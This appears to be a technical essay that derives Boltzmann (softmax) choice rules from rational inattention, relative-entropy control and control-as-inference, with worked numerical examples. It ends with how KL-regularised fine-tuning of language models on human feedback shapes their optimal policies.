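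These figures assume the agent can buy any amount of information. Matějka and McKay motivate the cost with an agent that asks yes-or-no questions at a fixed price each, so that the expected number of questions is proportional to the reduction in entropy. But one question about two equally likely states provides 0.693 nats, and an accuracy of 88.1% requires only 0.47 of a question. An agent can get close to that average by asking well-designed questions about a long batch of decisions. For an isolated decision, it has to ask a whole question or none, unless it can buy a noisy signal. If it asks, it is always right and keeps 0.653 after paying, compared with 0.717 for the agent that can buy 0.328 nats.

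Tishby and Polani (2011), in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, recognise that coding results hold only in the limit of long sequences. They suggest imagining an agent that either restarts its task indefinitely or shares its capacity among many simultaneous decisions. Both pictures fit a brain, or a company that makes many decisions, better than a person making a single important choice.

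### Sims's proposal

The economist Christopher Sims proposed in 1998 and 2003 that people have a limited capacity for processing information. According to Engh (2026), in *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets*, Sims wanted to explain why economic variables respond slowly to events.

Suppose, for example, that a firm wants its price to match a changing target, which is normally distributed with a variance of 1. The firm loses the square of the gap between price and target, plus 0.5 for each nat of information it uses about the target. It minimizes its expected total loss by leaving an average squared gap of 0.25. Its price then moves, on average, by three quarters of any change in the target, with some noise added. If the target's variance were below 0.25, the firm would ignore the target and never change its price.

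In Sims's 2003 version, the agent has a fixed capacity instead of a price per nat. Matějka and McKay note that for a single decision problem the choice probabilities have the same form, with the marginal value of capacity in place of the price. The two versions differ when the stakes change. If the payoff for matching the state doubles to 2, an agent facing a price of 0.5 per nat acquires 0.60 nats and is right 98.2% of the time, while an agent with a fixed capacity of 0.328 nats is still right only 88.1% of the time.

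The unit cost of information may also depend on the task. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) lets this cost vary with observable circumstances, since clearly organised information takes less effort to interpret. A change in β could then be due to a better-designed form rather than to the person taking more care.

### Deriving the choice rule

In Matějka and McKay's model, an agent can choose any signal about the state. After seeing the signal, it updates its beliefs and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. If two signals lead to the same action, the agent doesn't use the difference between them, so merging them lowers the cost and leaves the payoff unchanged. The best plan therefore has one signal for each action, and the cost of the signal equals the cost of the mutual information between state and action. This is why later work such as *The Uniqueness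 of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) can leave out the signal and put a cost directly on the joint distribution of states and actions.

Let U(a,s) be the payoff of action a in state s. The agent maximises

$$\sum_s\mu(s)\sum_a p(a|s)U(a,s)-\frac1\beta I.$$

Matějka and McKay solve this with Lagrange multipliers. A shorter route, which Steiner, Stewart and Matějka (2017) use in *Rational Inattention Dynamics*, goes through the free-energy problem. For any reference policy q that is the same in every state,

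$$\sum_s\mu(s)\,D\big(p(\cdot|s)\,\|\,q\big)=I+D(w\,\|\,q).$$

The last term is zero when q is the average policy w, and positive otherwise. Mutual information is therefore the smallest average relative entropy that any single reference policy can achieve. So we can let the agent choose q as well as p, and give it the objective

$$\sum_s\mu(s)\Big[\sum_a p(a|s)U(a,s)-\frac1\beta D\big(p(\cdot|s)\,\|\,q\big)\Big].$$

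With q fixed, the expression in brackets is the free energy for state s, and its maximiser is the weighted Boltzmann policy from before. With p fixed, the best q is w. At the optimum both conditions hold, so

$$p(a|s)=\frac{w(a)\exp(\beta U(a,s))}{\sum_b w(b)\exp(\beta U(b,s))}.$$

This is Matějka and McKay's theorem. The choice probabilities are logit in the true payoffs, even though the agent does not know them, and each action has a weight w(a) that does not depend on the state. The weight has the same effect as adding (1/β) log w(a) to the action's payoff.

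The exponential comes from the logarithm in the cost, as in the free-energy model. Fosgerau and colleagues showed that other information costs lead to other choice rules, and their result applies here too. In a 2010 talk, Tishby made the stronger claim that Shannon's measures are the only consistent way to trade information against reward. The theorem does not prove this claim, because it assumes Shannon's measure.

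### Finding the weights

Substituting the policy into the objective leaves a problem in the weights alone:

$$\max_w\ \sum_s\mu(s)\,\frac1\beta\log\sum_a w(a)\exp(\beta U(a,s)).$$

The objective is concave, so any local maximum is a global one. To test a set of weights, calculate for each action

$$r(a)=\sum_s\mu(s)\frac{\exp(\beta U(a,s))}{\sum_b w(b)\exp(\beta U(b,s))}.$$

The product w(a)r(a) is the average probability of taking a. The weights are optimal if and only if r(a) = 1 for every action with positive weight and r(a) ≤ 1 for every other action. An unused action passes this test when giving it a little weight would not raise the agent's payoff after information costs. Engh credits the test to Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019) and extends it to infinite sets of actions.

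There is usually no formula for the weights, but an algorithm named after Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto finds them:

1. Start with a positive weight for every action.
2. Calculate the policy p(a|s) that these weights imply.
3. Replace each weight with the average probability of that action under the policy.
4. Repeat until the weights stop changing.

Step 3 multiplies each weight by r(a), so it increases the weight of any action whose frequency exceeds its current weight. Engh shows that this moves the weights in the direction that most improves the agent's payoff. The algorithm can also serve as a simple picture of habit formation, in which the agent acts for a while, notices how often it took each action, and uses those frequencies as its new default. An action that starts with zero weight stays at zero, so the agent would never try an action it had ruled out at the start.

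### Two states and two actions

The agent in the earlier example gains 1 for matching the state and loses 0.5 per nat of information. If the states are equally likely, symmetry makes the weights equal, and the agent matches the state with probability e²/(e² + 1) = 0.881. The next table shows what happens when state 1 is more likely.

| Initial belief in state 1 | Weight of action 1 | Right in state 1 | Right in state 2 | Right overall | Information (nats) |
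|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 0.328 |
| 0.65 | 0.697 | 94.4% | 76.3% | 88.1% | 0.282 |
| 0.8 | 0.894 | 98.4% | 46.7% | 88.1% | 0.135 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 95% | 0 |

For a belief of 0.8, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm raises the weight of action 1 from 0.5 to 0.728, then 0.815, then 0.851, and converges to 0.894.

In the first three rows, whichever action the agent chooses, it believes with probability 0.881 that the action is right. This follows from a more general result of Caplin and Dean, which Steiner and colleagues use, that the optimal final beliefs do not depend on the initial belief, as long as the initial belief lies between them. An agent that starts with a belief of 0.8 acquires less information because it needs less to become 88.1% sure.

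A belief of 0.95 is above the 88.1% threshold, so the agent learns nothing and always takes action 1. The test confirms this, since r = 0.498 for action 2. An ordinary Boltzmann policy with β = 2 would be right only 88.1% of the time here, less than the 95% achieved by always taking action 1 without paying attention.

The agent is still wrong 5% of the time, but all its errors occur in state 2. When the stakes are the same in both states, no single β in the ordinary Boltzmann formula can fit an agent that is always right in one and always wrong in the other.

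### When the ordinary Boltzmann policy follows

Matějka and McKay prove that the weights are equal when swapping the actions' labels would not change the agent's initial beliefs. The choice rule is then the ordinary Boltzmann policy, and the other details of those beliefs do not matter. If unequal weights were optimal, then by symmetry the same weights in another order would be too, but the solution is unique when the actions can have different payoffs.

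In the running example, suppose the agent knows that the three actions are worth 3, 2 and 0, but all six ways of assigning these values to the actions are equally likely. At β = 1, the agent takes the best, middle and worst actions with the familiar probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035, and it uses 0.385 nats of information.

Suppose the agent knows which action is worth 3. There is then only one state, so mutual information is zero whatever the agent does, and the agent takes the best action every time for any positive β. In the free-energy model with a uniform prior, an agent with β = 1 takes the worst action 3.5% of the time, however familiar the choice. Rational inattention explains Boltzmann errors only when the payoffs vary in ways the agent has to find out about.

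Interchangeability is plausible for a shopper looking at unfamiliar products shelved in no particular order, but less so for a commuter who is choosing between a motorway and a side street and has used both before. Matějka and McKay show that when beliefs are fixed, the model satisfies a weaker form of IIA, in which the odds between two actions are the same in any two states that differ only in the payoff of a third action. When beliefs change, the weights change, which changes the odds.

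### Duplicate options and options the agent never takes

Duplicate actions no longer cause the red bus/blue bus problem. If the agent knows that two actions have the same payoff in every state, the objective depends only on the sum of their weights. The agent can therefore split an action's weight between two copies in any way without affecting the other actions. The agent's beliefs determine which options belong together, so the observer does not have to decide this as in a nested logit model.

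The same mechanism handles options that are similar but not identical. In one of Matějka and McKay's examples, a train is worth 0.5 for certain, while a red bus and a blue bus are each worth 1 if fast and 0 if slow, with equal probability. At an information price of 0.4, the result depends on the correlation between the buses:

- If both buses are always equally fast, they share half the choices between them.
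- If their speeds are independent, the agent takes one of the buses 85% of the time.
- If the correlation is −0.5, the agent never takes the train.

In the last case there is still a 12.5% chance that both buses are slow and the train is best. But one of the buses is usually fast, so the agent uses its attention to find out which. Calculating r for the train confirms that the train is not worth considering, and the same is true for any correlation below about −0.31.

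So an agent may never take an action that is sometimes the best one, and it never takes an action that is worse than some other action in every state. An ordinary Boltzmann policy gives both kinds of action a positive probability. An observer who assumed the agent followed such a policy would conclude from these choices that the train was extremely bad, when it is as good as either bus on average.

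The prediction that people never take dominated options may be too strong, because a shopper can pick up the wrong packet by mistake. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (Engh, 2025) adds a cost of identifying the options themselves. Every type of option present then has a positive probability of being chosen, and choices shift towards the most common types. In this model, a dominated outcome is a failure to identify the option rather than a deliberate choice.

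Adding an option can make an agent choose an existing one more often. Suppose state 1 has a probability of 0.8 and each nat of information the agent uses subtracts 0.5 from its payoff. Action A is worth 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, and action B is worth 0.5 in both. The agent always takes B, because finding out when A is better would subtract more than it gains. Now add action C, worth 3 in state 1 and −3 in state 2. The agent needs to know the state to use C safely, and once it knows, it can use A in state 2. It takes C about 80% of the time, A 20%, and never B.

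Matějka and McKay point out that no model in which people maximise utility plus random noise allows this, because in those models adding an option can never make an existing one more likely to be chosen. Fosgerau and colleagues' equivalence between those models and rational inattention holds for a single set of beliefs, so it does not rule out such differences between problems.

### Sequences of decisions

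Tishby and Polani extend the trade-off to Markov decision processes. They define the "information-to-go" of a state and action as the relative entropy between the distribution of future states and actions and a default distribution in which each state and each action is drawn independently. Like future reward, it satisfies a recursion, so a one-step lookahead can account for the whole future. Their algorithm alternates between this recursion and the Blahut-Arimoto update of the default action probabilities.

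They tested it in a simulated maze where each step carries a penalty of 1 until the agent reaches the target. When β is small, the agent wanders almost at random and needs little information, but takes a long time to arrive. As β rises, its policy becomes more precise and its route shorter. In the limit of infinite β, it takes a shortest route. If several policies are equally good, the algorithm selects the one that needs the least information. The calculation converged to a single policy for every finite β they tried, but they left a proof for later work.

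Information-to-go includes the environment's responses as well as the agent's decisions, so it restores the bonus for random outcomes that causal entropy removed. An agent with two worthless actions can favour the one that triggers a coin toss, even though choosing it takes no more information than choosing the other.

Tishby and Polani mention a version that counts only the information the agent itself uses. For given default weights w, its recursion is

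$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a],\qquad V(s)=\frac1\beta\log\sum_a w(a)\exp(\beta Q(s,a)),$$

where R(s,a) is the immediate reward. The policy is p(a|s) = w(a) exp(β(Q(s,a) − V(s))). This is the soft value recursion with weights. The agent then sets w to its average policy over the states it visits, and repeats. These states depend on the policy, so the problem in w is no longer concave, and the agent can get stuck with a habit that is only locally best. For example, an agent that usually turns left may keep ending up in places where turning left is right.

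Steiner and colleagues study an agent that remembers what it has learned. The state changes over time, and before each action the agent can acquire any signal about the states so far, with a penalty for the information. What it learns now affects its later beliefs, but it behaves as if it saw the state and were penalised for departing from a default rule, which it has also optimised. The default depends on the agent's past actions and any free information, but not directly on the state. With the default fixed, the problem can be solved without tracking beliefs, and the solution is a Boltzmann policy at each step with the default probabilities as weights.

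Since the default depends on past actions, the agent can appear to prefer repeating its actions. In one example, the agent tries to match the state in each of two periods, gaining 1 for each match, and each nat of information costs 1. The state starts at either of two values with equal probability and changes between the periods with probability γ. If γ is below about 0.16, the agent learns only in the first period and then repeats its action. With γ = 0.1, it is right 85.8% of the time in the first period and 78.7% in the second. If it faced only one period, it would be right 73.1% of the time. It learns more in the first of two periods because it can use the information twice.

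In another example, the agent has a fixed capacity of κ nats per period, and pays c for each period that it delays its decision. It gains 1 for correctly identifying a state that is equally likely to take either of two values. For a range of delay costs, the optimal accuracy is

$$\frac{\exp(\kappa/c)}{1+\exp(\kappa/c)},$$

whenever the agent decides. This is a Boltzmann policy with β = κ/c. If the agent can process 0.1 nats per period, a delay costs 0.05 and it has at most six periods, then β = 2. It is right 88.1% of the time and processes information for about 3.3 periods on average. Here the derivation ties β to two quantities that a researcher could in principle measure, which the earlier derivations do not do.

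### A fixed default or an optimised one

Most uses of the Boltzmann policy in machine learning keep the reference policy fixed. *Mutual Information Optimal Control of Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (Enami and Kashima, 2025) contrasts maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which fixes it to the uniform distribution, with mutual-information methods, which optimise it. *Soft Q-Learning with Mutual-Information Regularization* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Vrancx, 2019) gives a practical reason for optimising it. An entropy bonus encourages the policy to put probability on every action, which is undesirable when some actions are much more important than others.

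With a fixed uniform default over a finite set of actions, the policy is random at every finite β, but with an optimised default it can become deterministic, as it did in the two-state example when the agent was 95% sure. A second paper by the same researchers, *On Policy Stochasticity in Mutual Information Optimal Control of Linear Systems* (2025), finds both outcomes in linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian policies. It derives conditions under which the best policy responds to the state with some noise, and other conditions under which it is a fixed sequence of actions that ignores the state.

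The distinction matters for inferring preferences. Suppose an observer fits a logit model, with β = 2 and a constant for each action, to the choices of the agent that gives state 1 a probability of 0.8. The observer will estimate a bonus of 1.07 for action 1, which is more than the payoff for being right. But the agent has no preference for action 1. The bonus equals (1/β) log(w(1)/w(2)) and comes entirely from the environment.

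The mistake does no harm while the environment stays the same, because the model with the bonus predicts the choices perfectly. If the states become equally likely, the observer will predict that the agent is right 98.4% of the time in state 1 and 46.7% in state 2, or 72.6% overall. An agent that has optimised its weights for the new environment will be right 88.1% of the time in both states.

Steiner and colleagues apply this argument to John Rust's well-known study of when a bus company replaces its engines. If the price of an engine rises, the company buys fewer. It also has less reason to check whether an engine needs replacing, so its default probability of replacement falls too. A model that keeps the default fixed will therefore underestimate how strongly demand responds to price. The same reasoning suggests that studies of migration overestimate the cost of moving, because they count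 some of the effect of people not looking into wages elsewhere as part of that cost.

Steiner and colleagues also suggest a way to correct for the bonus. An action's default probability equals how often the agent takes it, averaged over the states, so an observer who sees the states and choices can estimate the default and subtract its effect. This separates payoffs from habits produced by costly information, but it still assumes that the agent has optimised its default.

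That assumption is more reasonable for an agent with long experience of a stable environment. An agent whose environment has just changed may keep its old weights for a while. In that case, the fixed-default prediction of 72.6% would be right at first, and the optimised prediction only once the agent had adapted.

### Who is uncertain?

Rational inattention models an agent's uncertainty about the state, rather than an observer's uncertainty about the agent as in the maximum-entropy derivations. Its formula for p(a|s) still describes an observer's view of the agent, because it gives the probability of an action in a state that the agent hasn't fully identified.

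The agent's signal fully determines its action. In the two-state example, the agent receives a signal, becomes 88.1% sure of one state, and takes the matching action because that has the higher expected payoff. It accepts noise in the signal because the information cost of removing it would exceed the increase in expected payoff, and it gains nothing from being unpredictable.

*Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* combines this noise with another source of apparent randomness by also averaging choice probabilities over shocks to people's tastes. Even if information were free and everyone took their best option, people facing the same options would still choose differently.

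Choices alone cannot show that the agent is uncertain. Steiner and colleagues' equivalence implies that an agent that sees the state perfectly but is penalised for departing from an optimised default makes the same choices with the same probabilities. An observer could try to tell the two agents apart by announcing the state. An inattentive agent that understood the announcement would always be right. An agent that already knew the state would learn nothing from it, and in the case of equally likely states it would still make mistakes 11.9% of the time. This test works only if reading the announcement takes no attention, so a researcher would have to make it very easy to understand.

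## Control with a relative-entropy penalty, from linear control to language-model training

A penalty for departing from a default policy also appears in control theory, the study of how to steer machines and other changing systems. The default is how the system moves when nobody steers it, as when a boat drifts with its engine off. Control theorists call this motion the system's passive dynamics. Researchers adopted relative entropy as the penalty largely because it makes optimal control much easier to calculate.

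### Making the Bellman equation linear

Let v(s) be the lowest expected total cost from state s until the task ends, where a cost is a negative reward. The Bellman equation sets v(s) equal to the cost of the best action now plus the average of v over the states that action may lead to. The equation takes a minimum over actions, which makes it nonlinear and usually hard to solve.

Todorov (2006), in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, removed the minimum by changing what the controller chooses. Instead of picking from a list of actions, the controller picks the probabilities of the next state, u(s′|s). It pays q(s) for being in state s, and 1/β for each nat of relative entropy between its choice and the passive dynamics p(s′|s). (Todorov sets β to 1.) The Bellman equation becomes

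$$v(s)=\min_u\Big\{q(s)+\frac1\beta D\big(u(\cdot|s)\,\|\,p(\cdot|s)\big)+\sum_{s'}u(s'|s)\,v(s')\Big\}.$$

This is the free-energy problem again, with the next state in place of the action and −v(s′) in place of its utility. If we write z(s) = exp(−βv(s)), the solution is

$$u^*(s'|s)=\frac{p(s'|s)\,z(s')}{\sum_{x}p(x|s)\,z(x)},\qquad v(s)=q(s)-\frac1\beta\log\sum_{s'}p(s'|s)\,z(s').$$

Multiplying the second equation by −β and exponentiating both sides gives

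$$z(s)=e^{-\beta q(s)}\sum_{s'}p(s'|s)\,z(s').$$

This equation is linear in z, so a computer can find the optimal controller by solving one system of linear equations. This method works only if future costs are not discounted, because a discount factor γ raises z(s′) to the power γ and makes the equation nonlinear.

Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, gives a one-step example in which the controller incurs a cost of 1 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The passive dynamics are a fair coin. At β = 1, the best controller reduces the chance of heads to 0.27, for a total cost of 0.380. The total cost would be 0.5 if the coin were left fair and log 2, or 0.693, if it were made to always land tails.

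### A worked chain

Suppose a walker stands on one of two spots between a ditch and home. Spot 1 is next to the ditch and spot 2 is next to home. Left alone, the walker steps in either direction with equal probability. Each step costs 1. Falling into the ditch ends the walk and costs another 5, while reaching home ends it at no further cost. With β = 1, the linear equations are

$$z_1=\frac{e^{-1}}{2}\,(e^{-5}+z_2),\qquad z_2=\frac{e^{-1}}{2}\,(z_1+1).$$

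| Spot | z | Expected cost v | Chance of stepping towards home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0363 | 3.316 | 96.6% |
| 2 | 0.1906 | 1.657 | 96.5% |

From spot 1, an uncontrolled walker ends in the ditch two thirds of the time and the controlled walker about 3.5% of the time. The controller could remove the risk entirely by forcing two steps towards home, but each step would add a cost of 1 + log 2, and the total of 3.386 is higher than the cost of accepting a small risk.

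Todorov interprets the penalty as payments. Before each step, the controller agrees to pay log(u/p) for whichever next state occurs, or to collect money if this value is negative. At spot 1, it pays 0.658 if the walker steps towards home and collects 2.684 if the walker falls into the ditch. The average payment is 0.544, which is the relative entropy.

Uncontrolled walks give the same solution, because z at any starting spot is the average of exp(−total cost) over the uncontrolled walks from that spot. From spot 1, half of these walks go straight into the ditch at a cost of 6, a quarter go straight home at a cost of 2, and a quarter return to spot 1 at a cost of 2. Therefore z₁ = ½e⁻⁶ + ¼e⁻² + ¼e⁻²z₁, which again gives 0.0363. An engineer can estimate z by simulating uncontrolled walks, without solving any equations, although the estimate is poor if good outcomes are rare.

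The solution is a Boltzmann policy over next states, with the passive dynamics as the reference policy. If each action has only one possible outcome, choosing the next state is the same as choosing an action. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) show in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* that the problem is then equivalent to an ordinary one with an entropy bonus. If outcomes are random, the controller can make lucky ones more likely in exchange for a relative-entropy penalty, which most agents cannot do. The absurd prediction about the lucky shortcut in RiskyPath came from assuming this ability, but the prediction would be right for Todorov's controller.

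### Path-integral control

Kappen (2005), in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, found a similar linear equation for continuous motion. In one dimension, a position x changes through its natural drift, a push u from the controller, and random noise with variance ν per unit of time. The push has a cost of ½Ru² per unit of time, and the position can have any cost. If J(x,t) is the lowest expected cost from x at time t, the best push is −(1/R)∂J/∂x. Substituting this push into the equation for J leaves a squared derivative, which makes the equation nonlinear. When Kappen writes J = −λ log ψ, the noise term produces another squared derivative, and the two cancel if λ = νR, which leaves a linear equation for ψ.

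In one dimension such a λ always exists. In several dimensions, it exists only if the noise covariance is proportional to BR⁻¹Bᵀ. Here R is now a matrix that gives the cost of pushing, and the matrix B gives the directions in which pushes move the system. Roughly, the cost of pushing must be lower in noisier directions, and the controller cannot push in a direction without noise.

This condition makes Kappen's cost of a push equal to λ times a relative entropy. Over a short time h, noise alone gives the position a normal distribution with variance hν, and a push u shifts the mean by hu. The relative entropy between the distributions with and without the push is hu²/(2ν). Multiplying it by λ = νR gives ½Rhu², the cost of the push, so λ corresponds to 1/β.

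The optimal push is a definite function of position and time, so Kappen's controller never randomises. In the delayed-choice problem, for example, the system must reach either +1 or −1 after a time T, and only pushing is costly. The best push is

$$u=\frac1T\Big(\tanh\frac{x}{\nu T}-x\Big).$$

With ν = 1 and x = 0.2, the best push is −0.05 when two units of time remain, so the controller steers gently back towards the middle. With half a unit left, the best push is +0.36, towards the nearer target. The controller waits because noise may still carry the system towards either target, so an early push could be wasted. Kappen compares this to a drunken spider that delays choosing between a narrow bridge and a detour around a lake.

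The exponential in this problem applies to whole paths. Each uncontrolled path gets a weight of exp(−cost/λ), and the controlled system follows the reweighted distribution. Its paths can therefore have an exact Boltzmann distribution even though the controller adds no randomness of its own.

### Physical assumptions and convenient ones

Some of these assumptions describe real machines. Most systems move even without control input. The controller cannot cause a transition that has zero probability under the passive dynamics, which is reasonable if those transitions are physically impossible. A penalty that grows with the square of the control input is also a common model of effort.

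The link between noise and cost is harder to defend physically. If an engineer halves the standard deviation of a motor's noise, the control cost of the same push quadruples in the model, but a smoother motor does not generally use four times the energy. Todorov lists this among the method's restrictions and suggests partly compensating by raising the costs of bad states. In Todorov's view, a more significant limitation is that noise and control must be able to cause the same transitions. A car in a crosswind violates this condition, because the wind can push it sideways but its engine and brakes cannot. The condition is more plausible if the noise comes from the motor itself.

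Recent work still relies on the condition. *The response field approach to path integral control* (2026) calls it a key condition for deriving the path integral, and *Bound-Optimized Task Choice for Path Integral Control* (2026) introduces it as a "simplifying assumption".

The assumption makes optimal policies faster to compute. When Todorov used the linear method to find shortest paths through a map of 190,914 internet routers, it was about five times faster than standard dynamic programming. The method can also approximate problems that have no relative-entropy cost. In a machine-repair problem, Todorov chose artificial passive dynamics and state costs so that each repair option kept its original cost. The resulting policy performed 0.9% worse than the best one, while a random policy performed 64% worse. The method also makes it simpler to infer state costs from observed behaviour, because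 the inference becomes a convex optimisation problem. These are good reasons to use the model for calculation, but they are not evidence that relative entropy is a real cost to any agent.

Penalties other than relative entropy can also give a linear equation. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) extends the method to Rényi divergences, a family that includes relative entropy as a special case.

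### Control as inference

The same exponential can also be derived by treating the choice of action as a probability problem. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds a yes-or-no "optimality" variable to each step and defines the probability of a yes as exp(r(s,a)), where r is the reward. Levine then infers which actions the agent probably took, given that every step was optimal.

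Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the rewards must not be positive. In the running example, subtracting 3 from every utility meets this condition. The three actions are then "optimal" with probabilities 1, 0.368 and 0.050, the same as their chances of acceptance in rejection sampling with a target of 3. If all three were equally likely beforehand, Bayes's rule gives the usual Boltzmann policy at β = 1.

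The name is misleading, because the middle action counts as optimal more than a third of the time although a better one is always available. The exponential comes entirely from the definition. If the probability of a yes were U(a)/3, the three actions would have probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Levine admits that the definition may look "peculiar and arbitrary" but defends it because the result has a natural form. Levine also shows that one can drop the variable and multiply each trajectory's probability by the exponential of its reward, so the variable adds no independent reason to expect Boltzmann choices.

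When outcomes are random, learning that every step was optimal is also evidence that the agent was lucky. Exact inference therefore favours risky actions, as in RiskyPath. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this optimism an artifact of exact inference. To correct it, Levine holds the transition probabilities fixed and finds the policy whose trajectory distribution is closest, in relative entropy, to the inferred one. This gives the same soft values as maximum causal entropy, but the policy no longer describes which actions the agent probably took, given that every step was optimal.

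The main benefit is that researchers can apply existing approximate-inference methods to control and can treat finding a policy and inferring a reward as two questions about the same model.

### The penalty as protection against an adversary

A penalty on relative entropy can also make sense for an agent that doesn't fully trust its utilities. In *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Lee show that maximising free energy is equivalent to playing a game against an imaginary adversary. The agent chooses a policy p, and the adversary then subtracts a charge C(a) from the utility of each action, where a negative charge is a subsidy. Larger charges carry exponentially larger penalties for the adversary. The agent solves

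$$\max_p\min_C\ \sum_a p(a)\big[U(a)-C(a)\big]+\sum_a p_0(a)\,e^{\beta C(a)}.$$

For a given policy, the adversary's best charge on action a is (1/β) log(p(a)/(βp₀(a))). In the running example with a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the charges on the Boltzmann policy equal the deliberation costs in the free-energy model (0.750, −0.250 and −2.250), and every action is then worth 2.250 to the agent. Ortega and Lee prove that the actions are always equally valuable at the solution, as in many games where players randomise.

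Suppose the adversary has a fixed budget and can make any charges C for which the average of exp(βC) over the reference policy is at most 1. The agent's guaranteed utility is then its free energy, which is 2.250 for the Boltzmann policy but only 1.901 for always taking the best action. For example, charges of 1, −1.5 and −3 are within the budget and change the utilities from 3, 2 and 0 to 2, 3.5 and 3. The expected utility is then 2.42 for the Boltzmann policy and 2 for always taking the originally best action.

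However, the budget excludes many ordinary cases in which an action is worth less than expected. Suppose the best action is worth 2 instead of 3 and nothing else changes. This change is outside the budget, because the adversary can lower one utility by that much only if it raises others. The Boltzmann policy now earns 1.93, less than the 2 from always taking the originally best action. Randomising helps here only if some alternatives improve when the originally best action gets worse.

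The game does not uniquely lead to the exponential policy either, because the best policy depends on the adversary's penalty. With a penalty of C²/4 for each action, for instance, the agent should choose the three actions with probabilities 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Ortega and Lee point out that their method also works for other penalties, and Pitis likewise concludes that robustness supports regularisation in general but not the Boltzmann policy in particular.

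For sequential problems, *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* proves a similar guarantee against changes in rewards. Its guarantee against changes in dynamics requires a different, pessimistic reward, which includes the logarithm of the original reward and a bonus for unpredictable outcomes. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that this reward is hard to calculate unless outcomes are equally unpredictable everywhere.

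They tested for this benefit by training simulated robots with and without an entropy bonus, then changing the task. In one test a robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and they searched for the most harmful displacement of the hole. Both robots coped with small displacements, but at 1.5 and 2 centimetres only the one trained with the bonus still succeeded. It had learned many routes to the hole, while the other always used the same one.

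In a navigation task, adding random noise to a standard policy got it around a new obstacle but also sent it into heavily penalized areas. The entropy-trained policy moved precisely near known hazards and varied its movements elsewhere. This is good evidence that learning several ways to do a task helps. It is weaker evidence for the exponential form, because the policy was mainly compared with standard training and with methods designed for robustness, and a different penalty on precision might have worked as well.

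### How an entropy bonus can mislead

An entropy bonus can also draw an agent away from its task. Suppose an agent can finish now for a reward of 1, or spend 20 steps in a room with ten buttons that do nothing. At β = 10, pressing buttons at random earns an entropy bonus of 20 × log(10)/10, or about 4.6, so the agent almost always enters the room. If the agent is instead penalized for departing from a uniform reference policy, pressing buttons at random brings no penalty and no bonus, so it enters the room only about once in 22,000 tries.

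Pitis proves a general bound on the reward lost by adding an entropy bonus. With n actions and a discount factor of at most γ, the loss is at most log n/(β(1 − γ)). For ten actions, β = 10 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 23, while an agent earning 1 per step would collect 100 in total. Pitis also proves that raising β never lowers the actual reward of the policy that is optimal for the combined objective. A developer can therefore reduce the loss by raising β, but this also reduces the variety that made the policy robust.

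### Tuning a language model

Developers use the version with a reference policy when they tune language models on human feedback. They train a reward model to score answers, often from people's comparisons, and then adjust the language model to earn higher scores. To keep it from changing too much, they penalise it for departing from a frozen earlier version, called the reference model. For a prompt x and an answer y, the objective is

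$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\frac1\beta D\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

This is the free energy with whole answers as actions, so the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(\beta r(x,y))}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)\exp(\beta r(x,y'))}.$$

(Some papers use β for the weight on the penalty, which is 1/β here.)

The problem also fits Todorov's framework well. A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state is the text so far, and the passive dynamics are the reference model's probabilities for the next token. Training changes those probabilities directly, and adding the chosen token to the text gives the next state with no further randomness. If the developer does not discount later tokens, the framework's assumptions hold here, though they were awkward for a car or a motor.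 For an unfinished answer, z is the average of exp(βr) over the reference model's possible completions, weighted by their probabilities.

Calling such a model "Boltzmann" could mean that its training objective has a Boltzmann optimum, that training reaches this optimum, or that the model's later choices follow a Boltzmann distribution based on its own goals. Only the first follows from the derivation.

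### What the optimum looks like

The optimal policy can be much less varied than its formula suggests. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either of two poems, and the reward model scores them 1.0 and 0.9. At β = 50 the optimal policy writes the higher-scoring poem 99.3% of the time. Researchers call this mode collapse: a model gives nearly the same answer every time. In this example the collapse is optimal under the objective rather than a failure of training, so training longer would not restore the variety.

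Equal rewards do not produce variety either. Suppose the reference model gives two correct answers with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and a wrong one with probability 0.6, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. At β = 2 the optimal probabilities are 0.623, 0.208 and 0.169. The first correct answer is still three times as likely as the second, as it was in the reference model, because both receive the same reward.

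The reference model also limits how often the optimal policy gives a high-scoring but unusual answer. If the reference model gives an answer once in a million tries, and that answer scores 1 higher than every other answer, then at β = 10 the optimal policy gives it only about 2% of the time. An observer who ignored the reference model might conclude that the answer had a low score.

### Whether training reaches the optimum

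The derivation of the optimum assumes that training can set the probability of each answer separately. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so changing the probability of one answer may change the probabilities of others, and the trained model has to be a compromise.

Even without this complication, training can be very uneven. Suppose a prompt has a good answer and a bad one, their scores differ by 1, and β = 5. The optimum adds 5 to θ, the log odds of the good answer. If training adjusts θ by following the exact gradient of the objective,

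$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=p(1-p)\Big(1-\frac{\theta-\theta_0}{5}\Big),$$

where p is the current probability of the good answer and θ₀ is the starting value of θ. Progress is slow when p is close to zero. If the good answer starts at 0.1%, getting halfway to the optimum takes about 59 times as long as it does from 10%.

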